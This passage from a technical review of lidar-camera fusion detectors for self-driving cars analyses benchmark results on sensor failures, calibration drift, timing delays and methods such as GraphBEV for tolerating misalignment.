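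Yu and colleagues suspect that TransFusion's retention ratio under camera failures is high, at 0.98, because images have little effect on the detector even when the cameras work. Adding images improved its NDS by only 1.5 points. The gain in mAP is similarly small, from 65.1 for the lidar-only version to 67.5 in the list by Deng and colleagues.

How much the images add depends on how good the lidar network already is. Liang and colleagues combined the same type of camera branch with three different lidar networks:

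| Lidar network | Lidar only (mAP) | With cameras (mAP) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointPillars | 35.1 | 53.5 | 18.4 |
| CenterPoint | 57.1 | 64.2 | 7.1 |
| TransFusion-L | 64.9 | 67.9 | 3.0 |

MVX-Net, which builds on PointPillars, belongs at the top of this table because it gains a lot from cameras and loses a lot without them. A high retention ratio under camera failure can mean that a detector handles the failure well or that it hardly used the cameras. Comparing the detector with its lidar-only version distinguishes these cases, but few robustness tables include that version.

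### Thin lidar data and missing lidar data

Cameras do help when the lidar still delivers a few points everywhere. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* deleted random lidar points and ran BEVFusion-MIT with and without images. The images added 3.8 points of mAP with the full point cloud, 7.0 with 60% of the lidar points removed, and 16.0 with 90% removed. At 90% removal, the detector scored 50.1 mAP with both sensors, compared with 34.1 with the damaged lidar alone and 35.6 with cameras alone.

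Removing the last tenth of the lidar points drops BEVFusion-MIT's score from 50.1 to 0.2, the latter measured by Park and colleagues. A series of tests that removes points gradually but stops at 90% would not reveal this drop.

The same thing happens locally when the lidar loses part of its view. With the lidar limited to 120 degrees, a third of the circle, the six fusion detectors in the first table keep between 30% and 34% of their mAP. That is roughly what they would keep if the cameras found nothing in the other two-thirds, although every camera there still works.

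Smaller gaps show the effect more precisely. Deng and colleagues deleted the lidar points in a single sector. If their detector, PoIFusion, found nothing in that sector and worked normally everywhere else, and if objects were spread evenly around the car, its expected score would be

$$\mathrm{mAP}(\theta) \approx 71.2 \cdot \left(1-\frac{\theta}{360^\circ}\right)$$

where 71.2 is its clean mAP and θ is the width of the sector.

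| Sector without lidar | Expected mAP | Measured mAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6° | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| 12° | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| 18° | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| 24° | 66.5 | 66.4 |

The fit is close enough to suggest that the cameras recover almost nothing inside the gap, even though Deng and colleagues randomly masked sensors during training. A 24-degree gap lowers PoIFusion's mAP nearly as much as blacking out all six cameras, which leaves 65.6 mAP. They count the 66.4 mAP with the gap as evidence of robustness because it exceeds their lidar-only baseline's 65.3. But that baseline had lidar data from the full circle, so the comparison is lenient.

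The pattern of the loss matters as much as the number of points lost. In *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection*, Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues (2023) tested removing half of the points at random and removing half of the beams. Random removal lowered mAP by 5.2% for BEVFusion-PKU and 8.7% for TransFusion, while removing beams lowered it by 12.0% and 28.1%. Random removal leaves some points on most objects, but a missing beam widens the vertical gap between its neighbours, and a small or distant object can fall entirely within that gap.

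With very few lidar beams, fusion detectors did worse than a detector that used no lidar. The camera-only FCOS3D scored 29.8 mAP in the same study, while TransFusion scored 27.1 with four beams and 2.2 with one, and BEVFusion-PKU scored 15.2 with one. The study's version of TransFusion scored 59.0 mAP on clean data, much lower than the published version, so its percentage drops are more informative than its absolute scores.

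Late fusion protects against lidar loss only if the camera detector can also detect objects in 3D. CLOCs, a late-fusion detector, pairs 3D boxes from a lidar detector with 2D boxes from an image detector and uses the matches to adjust its confidence in each candidate. The image detector produces no 3D boxes, so it cannot supply any when the lidar detector finds none. Kårefjärds and colleagues also tested CLOCs on KITTI data from a 64-beam lidar. With four beams left, its 3D score fell from 69.0 to 8.0, while that of the lidar-only PointPillars fell from 64.4 to 15.2.

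### Missing points or missing objects?

One set of results seems to contradict all this. Deleting lidar points from objects halves the scores of some fusion detectors and barely affects others:

| Detector | All points (mAP) | Object points deleted (mAP) | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 56.8 | 28.4 | 50% |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 34.6 | 52% |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 38.3 | 54% |
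| BEVFusion-PKU | 67.9 | 39.2 | 58% |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 60.8 | 87% |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 65.2 | 92% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 63.2 | 92% |

The CenterPoint row comes from Yu and colleagues and the others from Park and colleagues. The jump from 58% to 87% looks more like the result of two different tests than of different detectors. The test's ambiguous description could mean either a mild version, which removes some points from every object, or a harsh one, which removes all the points from half of the objects. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), for example, describes random point drops within the boxes, which suggests the milder version.

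Two checks support the idea that the table mixes both versions. BEVFusion-PKU lost only 5.2% when Kårefjärds and colleagues removed half of all points at random, so thinning the points on objects is unlikely to cause a 42% loss. Park and colleagues report that CMT scores 62.7 mAP at a deletion ratio of 0.9. If that ratio meant that nine objects in ten had no lidar points, CMT should score much closer to the 38.3 it gets without any lidar. A weighted average of its scores with and without lidar would be about 41.5.

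The origin of the numbers explains part of the mixture. The TransFusion result is identical to the one in Yu and colleagues, whose scores fit the harsher version, and Park and colleagues don't mark it as their own. But they mark BEVFusion-PKU, UniTR and the three detectors that lost little as reruns. BEVFusion-PKU and the nuScenes-R toolkit come from overlapping teams, so BEVFusion-PKU's code may apply the harsher deletion, but that wouldn't explain UniTR's result. Real differences between the detectors could also contribute. Testing all the detectors with both versions of the deletion would settle the question.

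Until someone does, BEVFusion-MIT's 63.2 is poor evidence that it can find an object the lidar misses. TransFusion's 34.6 mAP is more informative. If half of the objects kept all their points, they alone would account for about 33.5 of it, leaving roughly one point for all the objects that only the cameras could see. This estimate is rough because average precision does not add up exactly over objects, but it agrees with the blind-sector results. In the rainy scene with a white car and a black car, such a detector would probably report only the white one.

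### Black images and muddy images

In Yu and colleagues' nuScenes averages, three detectors scored higher with mud on the lens than with missing cameras: MVX-Net (45.5 against 32.7 mAP), PointAugmenting (40.7 against 37.0) and TransFusion (65.5 against 64.9). Only the camera-only DETR3D did slightly worse with mud, at 14.3 against 14.5. The paper nevertheless reports that all detectors did worse with mud, and suggests that neural networks handle a black image better than a partly covered one.

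These averages are also not directly comparable. The missing-camera score is the mean of two cases, one with the front camera missing (47.8 for MVX-Net) and one with only the front camera left (17.5). The mud test appears to dirty the images from all six cameras while leaving parts of each visible. The claim is closer to the truth if mud, which lowered MVX-Net's score by 15.5 points, is compared with the loss of a single camera, which lowered it by between 5.8 and 15.2 points. That comparison is still uneven, because mud damages six images and losing a camera affects only one.

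Park and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying both kinds of damage, mud and blackout, to all six cameras. Mud was less harmful for every fusion detector they tested. BEVFusion-MIT scored 64.8 with muddy images and 58.8 with black ones, DeepInteraction scored 64.5 and 53.9, and TransFusion scored 65.5 and 61.6.

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* found a similarly small effect with a different kind of dirt. It blurred the parts of each image covered by masks from WoodScape, a dataset of soiled camera lenses. The camera-only version of BEVFusion-MIT fell from 35.6 to 20.9 mAP, but the version with both sensors fell only from 68.5 to 65.7, which is still above the 64.7 it reaches with lidar alone. With black images, by contrast, the detector scored almost six points below its lidar-only result.

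The encoder still computes features from a black image, and the fusion layers mix them with the lidar features, so a black image is not equivalent to no image. On these figures, blanking out a moderately dirty camera would make detection worse unless the network had been trained with blank images. Both studies report only one overall level of soiling, so heavier dirt might reverse this result.

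## How much harm do calibration drift and timing errors do?

A fusion detector can also fail when both sensors deliver complete data, if it combines measurements from different places or moments. Most published tests show small losses when the camera data are misplaced or late and large losses when the lidar data are. But engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox found that camera data only a tenth of a second late severely degraded detection.

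### How an error moves a point

To find the image features that belong to a lidar point, a detector projects the point into the image. Deng and colleagues describe this as a rotation, a shift and a multiplication by the camera's intrinsic matrix. Written with the depth included, it is

$$d\,(u,\,v,\,1)^{\top} = K\,(R\,P + t)$$

P is the point in lidar coordinates, R and t are the extrinsic rotation and translation, and K is the intrinsic matrix. Dividing by the depth d gives the pixel (u, v).

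If the camera has turned by an angle δ since its last calibration, a point at distance z appears in the image as if it were shifted sideways by z·tan δ. At 50 m, the shift is 0.87 m for an error of 1 degree and 2.6 m for 3 degrees.

A rotation error shifts lidar points by about the same number of pixels at every distance. If an image is 1,600 pixels wide and covers 70 degrees, a 1-degree error shifts points near the centre by about 20 pixels. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide and 50 m away covers only about 14 pixels, so all of their lidar points are matched with image features from whatever is beside the person. The shift from a translation error shrinks with distance. In the same image, a 10 cm error moves a point by 23 pixels at 5 m but by only 2 pixels at 50 m. Beyond about 6 m, 1 degree of rotation therefore does more harm than 10 cm of translation.

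A timing error displaces an object by its relative speed multiplied by the delay. At 15 m/s, a delay of 0.05 s shifts the object by 0.75 m, and a delay of 0.5 s shifts it by 7.5 m. Relative speed includes the vehicle's own motion, so even a parked car appears in the wrong place. The vehicle can largely correct for its own motion, which it measures, but not for the motion of other objects.

If a predicted box followed the displaced data completely, it would still meet these of the four nuScenes matching distances:

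| Error | Displacement | Matching distances met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5°, object at 50 m | 0.44 m | 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m |
| 1°, object at 50 m | 0.87 m | 1, 2 and 4 m |
| 3°, object at 50 m | 2.6 m | 4 m |
| 5°, object at 50 m | 4.4 m | none |
| 0.05 s at 15 m/s | 0.75 m | 1, 2 and 4 m |
| 0.1 s at 15 m/s | 1.5 m | 2 and 4 m |
| 0.5 s at 15 m/s | 7.5 m | none |

This is close to a worst case, because a box follows the displaced data only if the detector takes its position from that sensor.

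### How large the errors are on real vehicles

Besides vibration and loose mountings, *MambaFusion* lists thermal expansion and mounting stress as causes of calibration drift, and Deng and colleagues add impacts and installation errors. Yu and colleagues argue that recalibrating while driving can't eliminate the problem, because bumpy roads keep shifting the camera.

There is little direct evidence on how far sensors drift in service. *MambaFusion* calls 0.5 degrees realistic, but takes the figure from earlier work. Yu and colleagues chose errors of up to 5 degrees for nuScenes-R and say this matches real conditions, but give no measurements. *MODISSA* (2021), which describes a test vehicle, estimates its lidars' remaining orientation error after calibration at less than 0.1 degrees, or 17 cm at 100 m. That error is relative to the vehicle's inertial navigation system, not to a camera. It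 also shows only how accurate a fresh calibration can be, not how long it lasts. Compared with 0.1 or 0.5 degrees, the 3 to 5 degrees in some benchmarks seem more likely to come from a knocked sensor than from ordinary wear.

Timing errors are better documented. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) reports that cameras typically take 30 to 60 images a second and lidars make 10 to 20 sweeps. A common kind of software pairs each image with the sweep whose timestamp is closest, and accepts the pair if the timestamps are within a set tolerance of each other. In the paper's test setup the tolerance was 0.1 s, and an object moving at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time. The software compares only the timestamps, so it can't detect a wrong one. Some systems stamp data when the computer receives or publishes them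 rather than when the sensor records them, which hides any delay in between.

Recent measurements give an idea of the usual size of these errors:

- *FGSCalib* (2026) used a stationary rig without hardware triggering. Images and lidar sweeps were a median of 11 ms apart and at most 103 ms. At 15 m/s, that would be 17 cm and 1.5 m.
- *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) tried different delays between lidar and cameras and checked how many of a road user's lidar points fell inside that person's or vehicle's outline in the image. The best delays for the three cameras were 30, 50 and 65 ms, so a single correction for the whole rig would not have worked.
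- *CATS-V2V* (2025) used data from moving vehicles. A spinning lidar measures different directions at different moments, so one timestamp can't be right for a whole sweep. Pairing data by timestamp left an offset of 61.5 pixels between object centres. Matching each object's own lidar points to the nearest image in time reduced it to 49.8 pixels, so most of the offset must have had other causes.

The most relevant measurement for driverless cars comes from Zoox. In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) examined a 30-minute log from a busy scene, chosen to put the vehicle's computer under stress. The cameras and lidars shared a synchronised clock, and each camera fired as the lidar beam passed through its view. Even so, the camera or the lidar data sometimes reached the detector one frame (0.1 s) late, because synchronised capture doesn't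 prevent delays in processing and transmission. Fan and colleagues show the distribution of delays but don't say what share of frames was late.

### Moving the cameras

The calibration errors in nuScenes-R and Waymo-R affect only the cameras, while the lidar points and the annotated boxes stay where they were. All scores are mAP:

| Detector | nuScenes, clean | nuScenes, misaligned | Waymo, clean | Waymo, misaligned |
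| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 50.8 | 59.7 | 54.9 |
| DETR3D (camera only) | 34.9 | 24.2 | 16.2 | 8.0 |

TransFusion's score barely changes, while MVX-Net loses ten points on nuScenes, partly because MVX-Net gains more from images. The way each detector looks up image features probably matters too. MVX-Net pairs each lidar point with the image features at exactly one projected position, so an error of a few degrees can pair a car's points with the features of the road.

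TransFusion tolerates these errors better, because the weight it gives to image features falls off gradually around each provisional box. A car seen from the side at 50 m has a box with a projected radius of about 2.4 m. With σ = 1 in the weighting formula, the car's true centre still has a weight of 0.88 after an error of 1 degree and 0.30 after 3 degrees. For a pedestrian with a radius of about 1 m at the same distance, the weights are 0.47 and 0.001. The design therefore tolerates small errors on large objects, but a large error on a small object leaves almost no weight at its true centre. TransFusion then still has its lidar box, which the calibration error doesn't move. With misaligned images it scores 66.5, slightly above the 65.1 of its lidar-only version, so the images probably still helped.

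Kårefjärds and colleagues varied the size and type of error separately. They trained one detector with several alternative fusion steps, the layers that merge the camera and lidar features, and then added noise to the camera positions up to the limit shown (mAP):

| Fusion step | No error | 10 cm | 1 m | 1° | 3° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in BEVFusion-PKU | 57.2 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 54.5 | 46.4 |
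| As in BEVFusion-MIT | 48.7 | 48.5 | 41.7 | 46.8 | 37.7 |
| Adding the features | 55.3 | 55.3 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 46.7 |
| Stacking the features | 47.3 | 47.3 | 41.7 | 46.5 | 37.4 |

The results fit the geometry, since the displacement caused by a rotation grows with distance. A 1° rotation does more harm than a 10 cm shift for every fusion step, as expected if most objects are more than 6 m away. A 1 m shift does more harm than a 1° rotation, because the shift is the larger error at distances under 57 m. A 3° rotation does more harm than a 1 m shift, because the rotation is the larger error beyond 19 m.

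The layers that help BEVFusion-MIT absorb small offsets between its two grids do not protect it against camera rotation. At 3 degrees of rotation, its fusion step keeps 77% of its score, while simple addition keeps 84%, probably because normal training does not expose the layers to a rotated camera. At the same error, the BEVFusion-PKU fusion step loses 10.8 points, much more than TransFusion loses in nuScenes-R, so TransFusion's result does not show that camera misalignment is harmless in general.

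*MambaFusion* reports that its detector, run without its alignment module, keeps 96.7% of its clean score at a rotation of 0.5 degrees. If 0.5 degrees is typical, ordinary drift lowers the score by a few percent.

Deng and colleagues tested only translation. Random offsets of up to 1 m lowered PoIFusion's mAP from 71.2 to 69.4, still well above the 65.3 of its lidar-only version, and offsets of up to 20 cm lowered it by only 0.1 points. They present this as robustness to misalignment in general, but they did not test rotation, which is the more worrying kind of drift. A camera on a car could easily turn by a degree, whereas it is unlikely to shift by a metre without anyone noticing, and rotation does more harm than translation at long range.

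### Moving the lidar

MultiCorrupt seems to contradict the results for TransFusion. In that benchmark, Beemelmanns and colleagues found that spatial misalignment left TransFusion with only 68.5% of its NDS, the lowest share of the five detectors:

| Detector | NDS kept, spatial misalignment | NDS kept, temporal misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMT | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| DeepInteraction | 73.1% | 76.8% |
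| SparseFusion | 71.4% | 77.7% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 70.5% | 74.2% |
| TransFusion | 68.5% | 77.7% |

In nuScenes-R, TransFusion kept 99.7% of its NDS. MultiCorrupt's rotations average about 0.9 degrees over all frames, compared with 2.5 degrees in nuScenes-R if its errors are spread evenly between 0 and 5 degrees.

The likely explanation is that the two benchmarks move different sensors. In nuScenes-R, the lidar points still line up with the annotated boxes, so a detector that takes positions from lidar places its predicted boxes correctly. In MultiCorrupt, the point cloud appears to move while the annotated boxes stay fixed. Beemelmanns and colleagues don't say so outright, and their overview marks the corruption as affecting both sensors. But they list spatial misalignment among the lidar disturbances when explaining TransFusion's weakness.

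TransFusion's small loss from missing camera images supports the same conclusion. Shifting the cameras could hardly reduce its NDS by 31.5% if deleting images in a similar share of the data reduces it by 1.5%. Inspecting the benchmark's code would settle the question.

If this reading is right, the MultiCorrupt figure combines the effects of two misalignments, one between the sensors and one between the lidar data and the ground-truth labels. The second would lower even a lidar-only detector's score.

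TransFusion does worse than if it had found nothing in the affected frames. On average, 40% of the data are affected, so if it found nothing there and worked normally in the rest, it would keep about 81% of its NDS, because the half of NDS that measures box accuracy would not change. Misplaced boxes lower precision because they count as false detections, and boxes that still match an object have larger position errors. Rotation alone probably wouldn't do so much damage, since a 3-degree error moves an object 20 m away by only about 1 m. MultiCorrupt also shifts the sensors, by a distance that its list of settings doesn't give, and this may explain part of the loss.

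BEVFusion-MIT keeps slightly more of its score than TransFusion in this test, even though it uses the calibration early on. Beemelmanns and colleagues may be right that detectors of this kind are particularly sensitive to spatial misalignment, but early use of the calibration can't be the main factor in this test.

Both benchmarks resemble faults that could happen to a car, with nuScenes-R corresponding to a camera that slips on its mount and MultiCorrupt to a lidar that slips on the roof. The lidar fault is more dangerous because the detector then reports objects in the wrong place relative to the car. If the lidar rotates by one degree, an oncoming car at 50 m appears about a quarter of a lane to the side of its true position.

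### Late lidar data

Frozen frames produce the same asymmetry. With half of one sensor's frames frozen and the annotated boxes still current, Yu and colleagues measured these mAP scores on nuScenes:

| Detector | Clean | Lidar frozen | Cameras frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 33.4 | 65.9 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 35.2 | 48.3 |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 25.3 | 42.1 |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 56.8 | 26.1 | – |
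| DETR3D (camera only) | 34.9 | – | 17.3 |

Losses grow roughly linearly with the share of frozen frames, and TransFusion fits the simplest possible rule,

$$\mathrm{mAP}(q) \approx (1-q)\cdot \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{clean}}$$

where q is the share of frames with frozen lidar. With q = 0.5 it predicts 33.45, and the measured score is 33.4. In effect, a frame with frozen lidar is worth nothing to TransFusion. That is plausible if the previous frame means the previous annotated one, which in nuScenes is half a second old.

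CenterPoint uses no images, so it can't suffer from a mismatch between camera and lidar data, yet it loses more than half its score when the lidar is frozen. Most of the harm from frozen lidar therefore comes from outdated positions rather than from mismatched data in the fusion step. Aligning the camera with the old lidar data would not help.

Shahriar and colleagues tested this directly, though their subject is deliberate attack. A detector's reaction to a late frame doesn't depend on who delayed it. They ran BEVFusion on nuScenes with one or both sensors late by one frame, and measured average precision for cars:

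| Late by one frame | Score for cars |
| --- | --- |
| Neither sensor | 88.8 |
| Cameras (7.4% lower) | about 82 |
| Lidar | 30.5 |
| Both | 9.6 |

The score was lowest when both sensors were late by the same amount, even though their data matched each other again. When only the lidar was late, the current images evidently saved some detections that the old lidar data would have misplaced. Longer lidar delays did little further harm, which suggests that a one-frame delay already misplaced most affected cars by more than the matching distance. Shahriar and colleagues give delays only in frames, so their length in milliseconds is unclear. Pedestrians move more slowly, and a late lidar lowered their score less, from 88.1 to 57.2.

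A delay of one frame on KITTI, roughly 0.1 s because the lidar turns about ten times a second, cut MVX-Net's score for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. The drop is partly due to KITTI's strict matching rule, which usually requires a predicted car box to overlap the real one by 70%. The box for a 4 m car fails this test if it is off by about 0.7 m along the car's length, and a relative speed of only 7 m/s produces that error in 0.1 s. The nuScenes rule, which allows matching distances of up to 4 m, would penalise the same boxes less.

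Timing errors were also harmful in other tests. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compares detectors on nuScenes-C. Three of them score between 67 and 68 mAP under spatial misalignment, but between 59 and 60 under temporal misalignment.

The linear trend is less certain than the size of the harm. In MSC-Bench, Liu and colleagues found a sharp drop in performance at the third severity level, even though the share of frozen frames rises in equal steps and should have produced even losses. The published settings don't explain the difference.

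### Late camera images

TransFusion lost only one point when half of its camera frames froze. If that loss came entirely from the frozen frames, it would have scored about 64.9 mAP on them, nearly the same as its lidar-only version, so the old images seem to have neither helped nor hurt. MVX-Net, which depends more on images, lost 12.7 points on nuScenes but only 1.5 on Waymo. On KITTI, Shahriar and colleagues found that late images made almost no difference to MVX-Net.

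The Zoox results are very different. Fan and colleagues trained a detector on synchronised data and then made the camera 0.1 s late. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

| Camera input | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On time | 52.8% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| 0.1 s late | 36.6% | 6.3% | 14.1% |
| Removed | 52.9% | 30.1% | 30.9% |

This detector performed far worse with delayed camera images than with none. Its training had included examples with one sensor's features missing, so it could work without images, but it had not been trained on out-of-date ones.

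The design also gives the camera a more central role than TransFusion does. Fan and colleagues arrange the lidar points in the camera's view, move them to the time of the image, and predict boxes in the camera's coordinates, so a late image makes the frame of reference for both the points and the boxes late too.

Some of the collapse may be specific to this setup, in which the detector receives the time difference between each lidar point and the image as an input. A late camera produces time differences that did not occur in the baseline's training, and these unfamiliar values could lower the score by themselves. Misalignment alone hardly seems enough to cut the score by three quarters, since a pedestrian walks only about 15 cm in a tenth of a second and moving the lidar points to the image's time should compensate for the vehicle's own motion. Fan and colleagues didn't test a version without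 the time-difference input, so their results don't separate its effect from that of misalignment.

Late images can also harm tracking, which links detections over time to follow each object. In tests by Shahriar and colleagues, a camera delay of three frames lowered the tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. They suggest that the tracker relies on visual detail that sparse lidar points don't provide.

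## Can misalignment be corrected or tolerated?

Engineers can correct misalignment by estimating the error and removing it, or tolerate it by building a fusion detector that depends less on exact projection. Correction works well in a workshop but is still unreliable on the road. Tolerant detectors lose only a few points of accuracy in published tests, but those tests mostly cover errors in the camera's position, not data that arrives late.

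### Estimating the calibration error

In a workshop, technicians calibrate a camera and a lidar by showing both sensors an object of known shape, such as a checkerboard. *Can a Display Be Used for Rapid LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration?* (2026) uses a screen as the target. It reports errors of 0.28 to 0.36 degrees and 0.5 to 0.7 cm from a single shot with two types of lidar. An error of 0.3 degrees displaces a point 50 m away by 26 cm. This is small enough for fusion, since even a 0.5-degree error lowered the score of MambaFusion's detector by only about 3%.

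A car in traffic has no calibration target, so online calibration has to use whatever is in the scene. One classical method matches edges. The outline of a parked car usually appears as a jump in depth in the point cloud and a change in brightness in the image, and with the right calibration the two should line up. Other methods maximise mutual information, a measure of how well the lidar values predict the image values at the same place.

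Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, tested edge matching on 27 drives from the Argoverse 2 dataset, after adding known calibration errors. Their program selects lidar points at depth jumps, projects them into the front camera's image and computes a cost J from their distances to the nearest image edges. It then searches for the correction with the lowest cost:

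$$\Delta\hat{T} = \arg\min_{\Delta T \in \mathcal{B}} J(\Delta T), \qquad T_{\text{corr}} = \hat{T}\,\Delta\hat{T}$$

Here T̂ is the calibration that may be wrong, and B limits the search to about 14 degrees and 45 cm in each direction.

The search increased the average error from 1.25 to 6.24 degrees when it used one frame at a time. Foliage, shadows and road texture create image edges without a jump in depth, so a wrong calibration can match the edges better than the true one. In a diagnostic sample of small errors, the search settled on such a wrong calibration 93% of the time. It also moved away from the correct calibration when it started there.

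Combining 20 frames should help, because accidental matches change from frame to frame while the calibration stays the same. It did reduce large rotation errors, but it increased the position error.

A vehicle could still use an unreliable correction method if it could tell good corrections from bad ones. Ma and Yan gave each single-frame correction a confidence score and measured how often a good correction scored higher than a bad one. It did so 65% of the time for large errors and 51% for small ones, where 50% is chance. Pooling large and small errors raised the figure to 75%, but only because the score partly reflected the size of the error. In a final test on 15 drives, a cautious rule accepted no corrections, and applying every correction made the vehicle's estimate of its own path less accurate.

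Most recent methods train a network to output the correction directly, an approach that goes back to RegNet, CalibNet and LCCNet. The network receives an image and a depth map made by projecting the lidar points with the current calibration. For training, researchers take well-calibrated recordings and add known errors to the calibration. *Native-Domain Cross-Attention for Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration Under Large Initial Perturbations* (2026) tests its network with combined starting errors of up to 10 degrees in rotation and 50 cm in translation.

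| Method | Starting error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Display as target, one shot | – | 0.28–0.36° and 0.5–0.7 cm |
| Edge matching, one frame | 1.25° on average | 6.24°; position error grows by 25 cm |
| Edge matching, one frame | 7.52° on average | 7.34°; position error grows by 13 cm |
| Edge matching, 20 frames | 5–10° | rotation error shrinks by 2.5°; position error grows by 18 cm |
| Native-domain network | 10° and 50 cm | within 2° and 5 cm in 88% of cases; within 1° and 2.5 cm in 41% |

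The network's limits apply to the root mean square error over three axes, so a total rotation error of up to 1.7 degrees can count as "within 1 degree". Reducing a 10-degree error to 1 or 2 degrees would be very useful after something has knocked a camera out of place. But ordinary drift is perhaps half a degree, and a remaining error of 1 or 2 degrees would do more harm than that. The network is more accurate when the starting error is smaller, but it would have to be much more accurate to be worth running all the time.

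### Networks that memorise the car

*SynCalib* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with such results. Calibration networks usually train on a few public datasets, each with a fixed arrangement of sensors, so with the correct calibration the lidar points always cover the image in much the same pattern. A network can memorise this pattern and measure how far the current projection departs from it, without learning how the image and the point cloud correspond.

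A network that ignores the image and looks only at the pattern of projected lidar points would do well in the usual test, where researchers distort the calibration and leave the sensors alone. In real drift, the camera moves but the software keeps projecting lidar points with the factory calibration. Only the image changes, so the network would not detect the error.

Zhu and colleagues therefore generate training data in which the sensors themselves move. They start from simulated 360-degree images with known depth, place a virtual camera and lidar in each scene with a known misalignment between them, and project the lidar points with the nominal calibration, as a real car would. They report that networks trained on these data transfer better to sensor arrangements they haven't seen.

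*DST-Calib* (2026) addresses the same problem by using a separate vision network to turn the image into a depth map, so the calibration network compares depth with depth. It trains with one of the two cameras in the KITTI dataset and reports results for both, a simple test of whether the network has memorised one camera's position.

Testing on real drift is harder, because nobody knows the true calibration of a car that has been on the road for months. Even the display method has no ground truth for its real recordings. It was tested by calibrating several cameras to the same lidar and comparing the results with a separate calibration between the cameras. By that measure, its single-shot rotation error was 0.38 degrees on one device and 1.46 degrees on another, so the 0.3 degrees in the table may be too low for some hardware.

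### Synchronising clocks and compensating for motion

A calibration correction is a single rotation and shift. Ma and Yan note that it cannot fix the mismatch when software pairs an image with the wrong lidar sweep, so timing errors need separate remedies.

Hardware synchronisation gives all sensors a common clock, which the vehicle distributes over its network or takes from a satellite receiver. A trigger then fires each camera as the lidar beam crosses its view, as on the nuScenes cars, and each sensor timestamps its data at the moment of measurement. This removes most of the timing offset that sensors would have if they ran freely, but not later delays in processing and transmission like those at Zoox.

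If the timestamps are right, motion compensation can correct for part of the remaining gap. The vehicle tracks its own position and heading, which together form its pose W(t). Software can move a lidar point p, measured at time $t_l$, to where it would appear from the vehicle at the time of the image, $t_c$:

$$p' = W(t_c)^{-1}\,W(t_l)\,p$$

Ma and Yan apply this correction to a gap of about 10 ms, to keep the car's motion from appearing as calibration error in their search. Even in 10 ms, a car turning at 30 degrees a second rotates by 0.3 degrees, about as much as the error left by a good workshop calibration. They used recorded poses, but a moving car would have to rely on live estimates.

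The formula also assumes that all other objects are stationary. Correcting for an oncoming car's motion requires an estimate of its speed, which the detector itself is supposed to produce.

### GraphBEV, a detector that tolerates calibration errors

*GraphBEV* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2024) modifies BEVFusion-MIT to cope with calibration errors. The unmodified detector projects lidar points into the image to help the camera branch estimate depth, and assigns each point's distance to the pixel it lands on. If the calibration is slightly off, a pixel on a pedestrian may get the distance of the wall behind, and the network then places the pedestrian's image features at the wall.

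GraphBEV's first addition, LocalAlign, offers the network several depths to choose from:

1. The software projects the lidar points into the image as before.
2. For each pixel that receives a point, a nearest-neighbour search finds the eight closest such pixels and collects their depths.
3. Convolutional layers encode the pixel's own depth together with the eight neighbouring ones and combine them with the image features.
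4. From this combination, the network predicts a probability for each possible depth and distributes the image features over the BEV grid accordingly.

If the pedestrian's true distance is among the neighbours, the network can use the appearance of the image to favour it over the wall's.

The second addition, GlobalAlign, deals with offsets that remain between the two BEV grids. During training, it shifts the camera features at random. Convolutional layers then predict a two-dimensional offset for every grid cell, and the network resamples the lidar features at the offset positions and processes them further. A loss compares the result, $F^{D}$, with the fused features $\hat{F}$ from before the random shift:

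$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{F}_i - F^{D}_i\big)^2$$

N is the number of elements compared. In use, the random shift is gone but the network still predicts offsets.

The tests use the spatial misalignment from Dong and colleagues' benchmark. The successor, by Song, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GraphBEV++*, adds more detectors to the comparison. It comes in one version for detectors that merge BEV grids and another for detectors that use queries. All scores are mAP on nuScenes:

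| Detector | Aligned | Misaligned | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransFusion | 67.3 | 66.4 | 0.9 |
| SparseFusion | 70.4 | 64.7 | 5.7 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 60.8 | 7.7 |
| BEVFormer-M | 70.9 | 63.2 | 7.7 |
| GraphBEV | 70.1 | 69.1 | 1.0 |
| GraphBEV++ (grid) | 70.7 | 69.3 | 1.4 |
| GraphBEV++ (query) | 71.4 | 69.1 | 2.3 |

With misaligned images, BEVFusion-MIT scores less than the 65.1 that TransFusion-L reaches with lidar alone, so the images do more harm than good. GraphBEV, a grid-based detector, stays four points above that lidar-only score. It loses about as little accuracy to misalignment as TransFusion, which has no alignment module, and it is more accurate.

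LocalAlign accounts for most of the improvement. Alone, it raises BEVFusion-MIT's score under misalignment from 60.8 to 67.0, while GlobalAlign alone raises it to 63.1. Together, the two modules add about 8 ms to a processing time of 133 ms. On the Waymo Open Dataset, with a tenth of the training data, misalignment lowers the vehicle mAP of another detector, UniTR, by 5.1 points without the GraphBEV++ modules and by 2.0 points with them.

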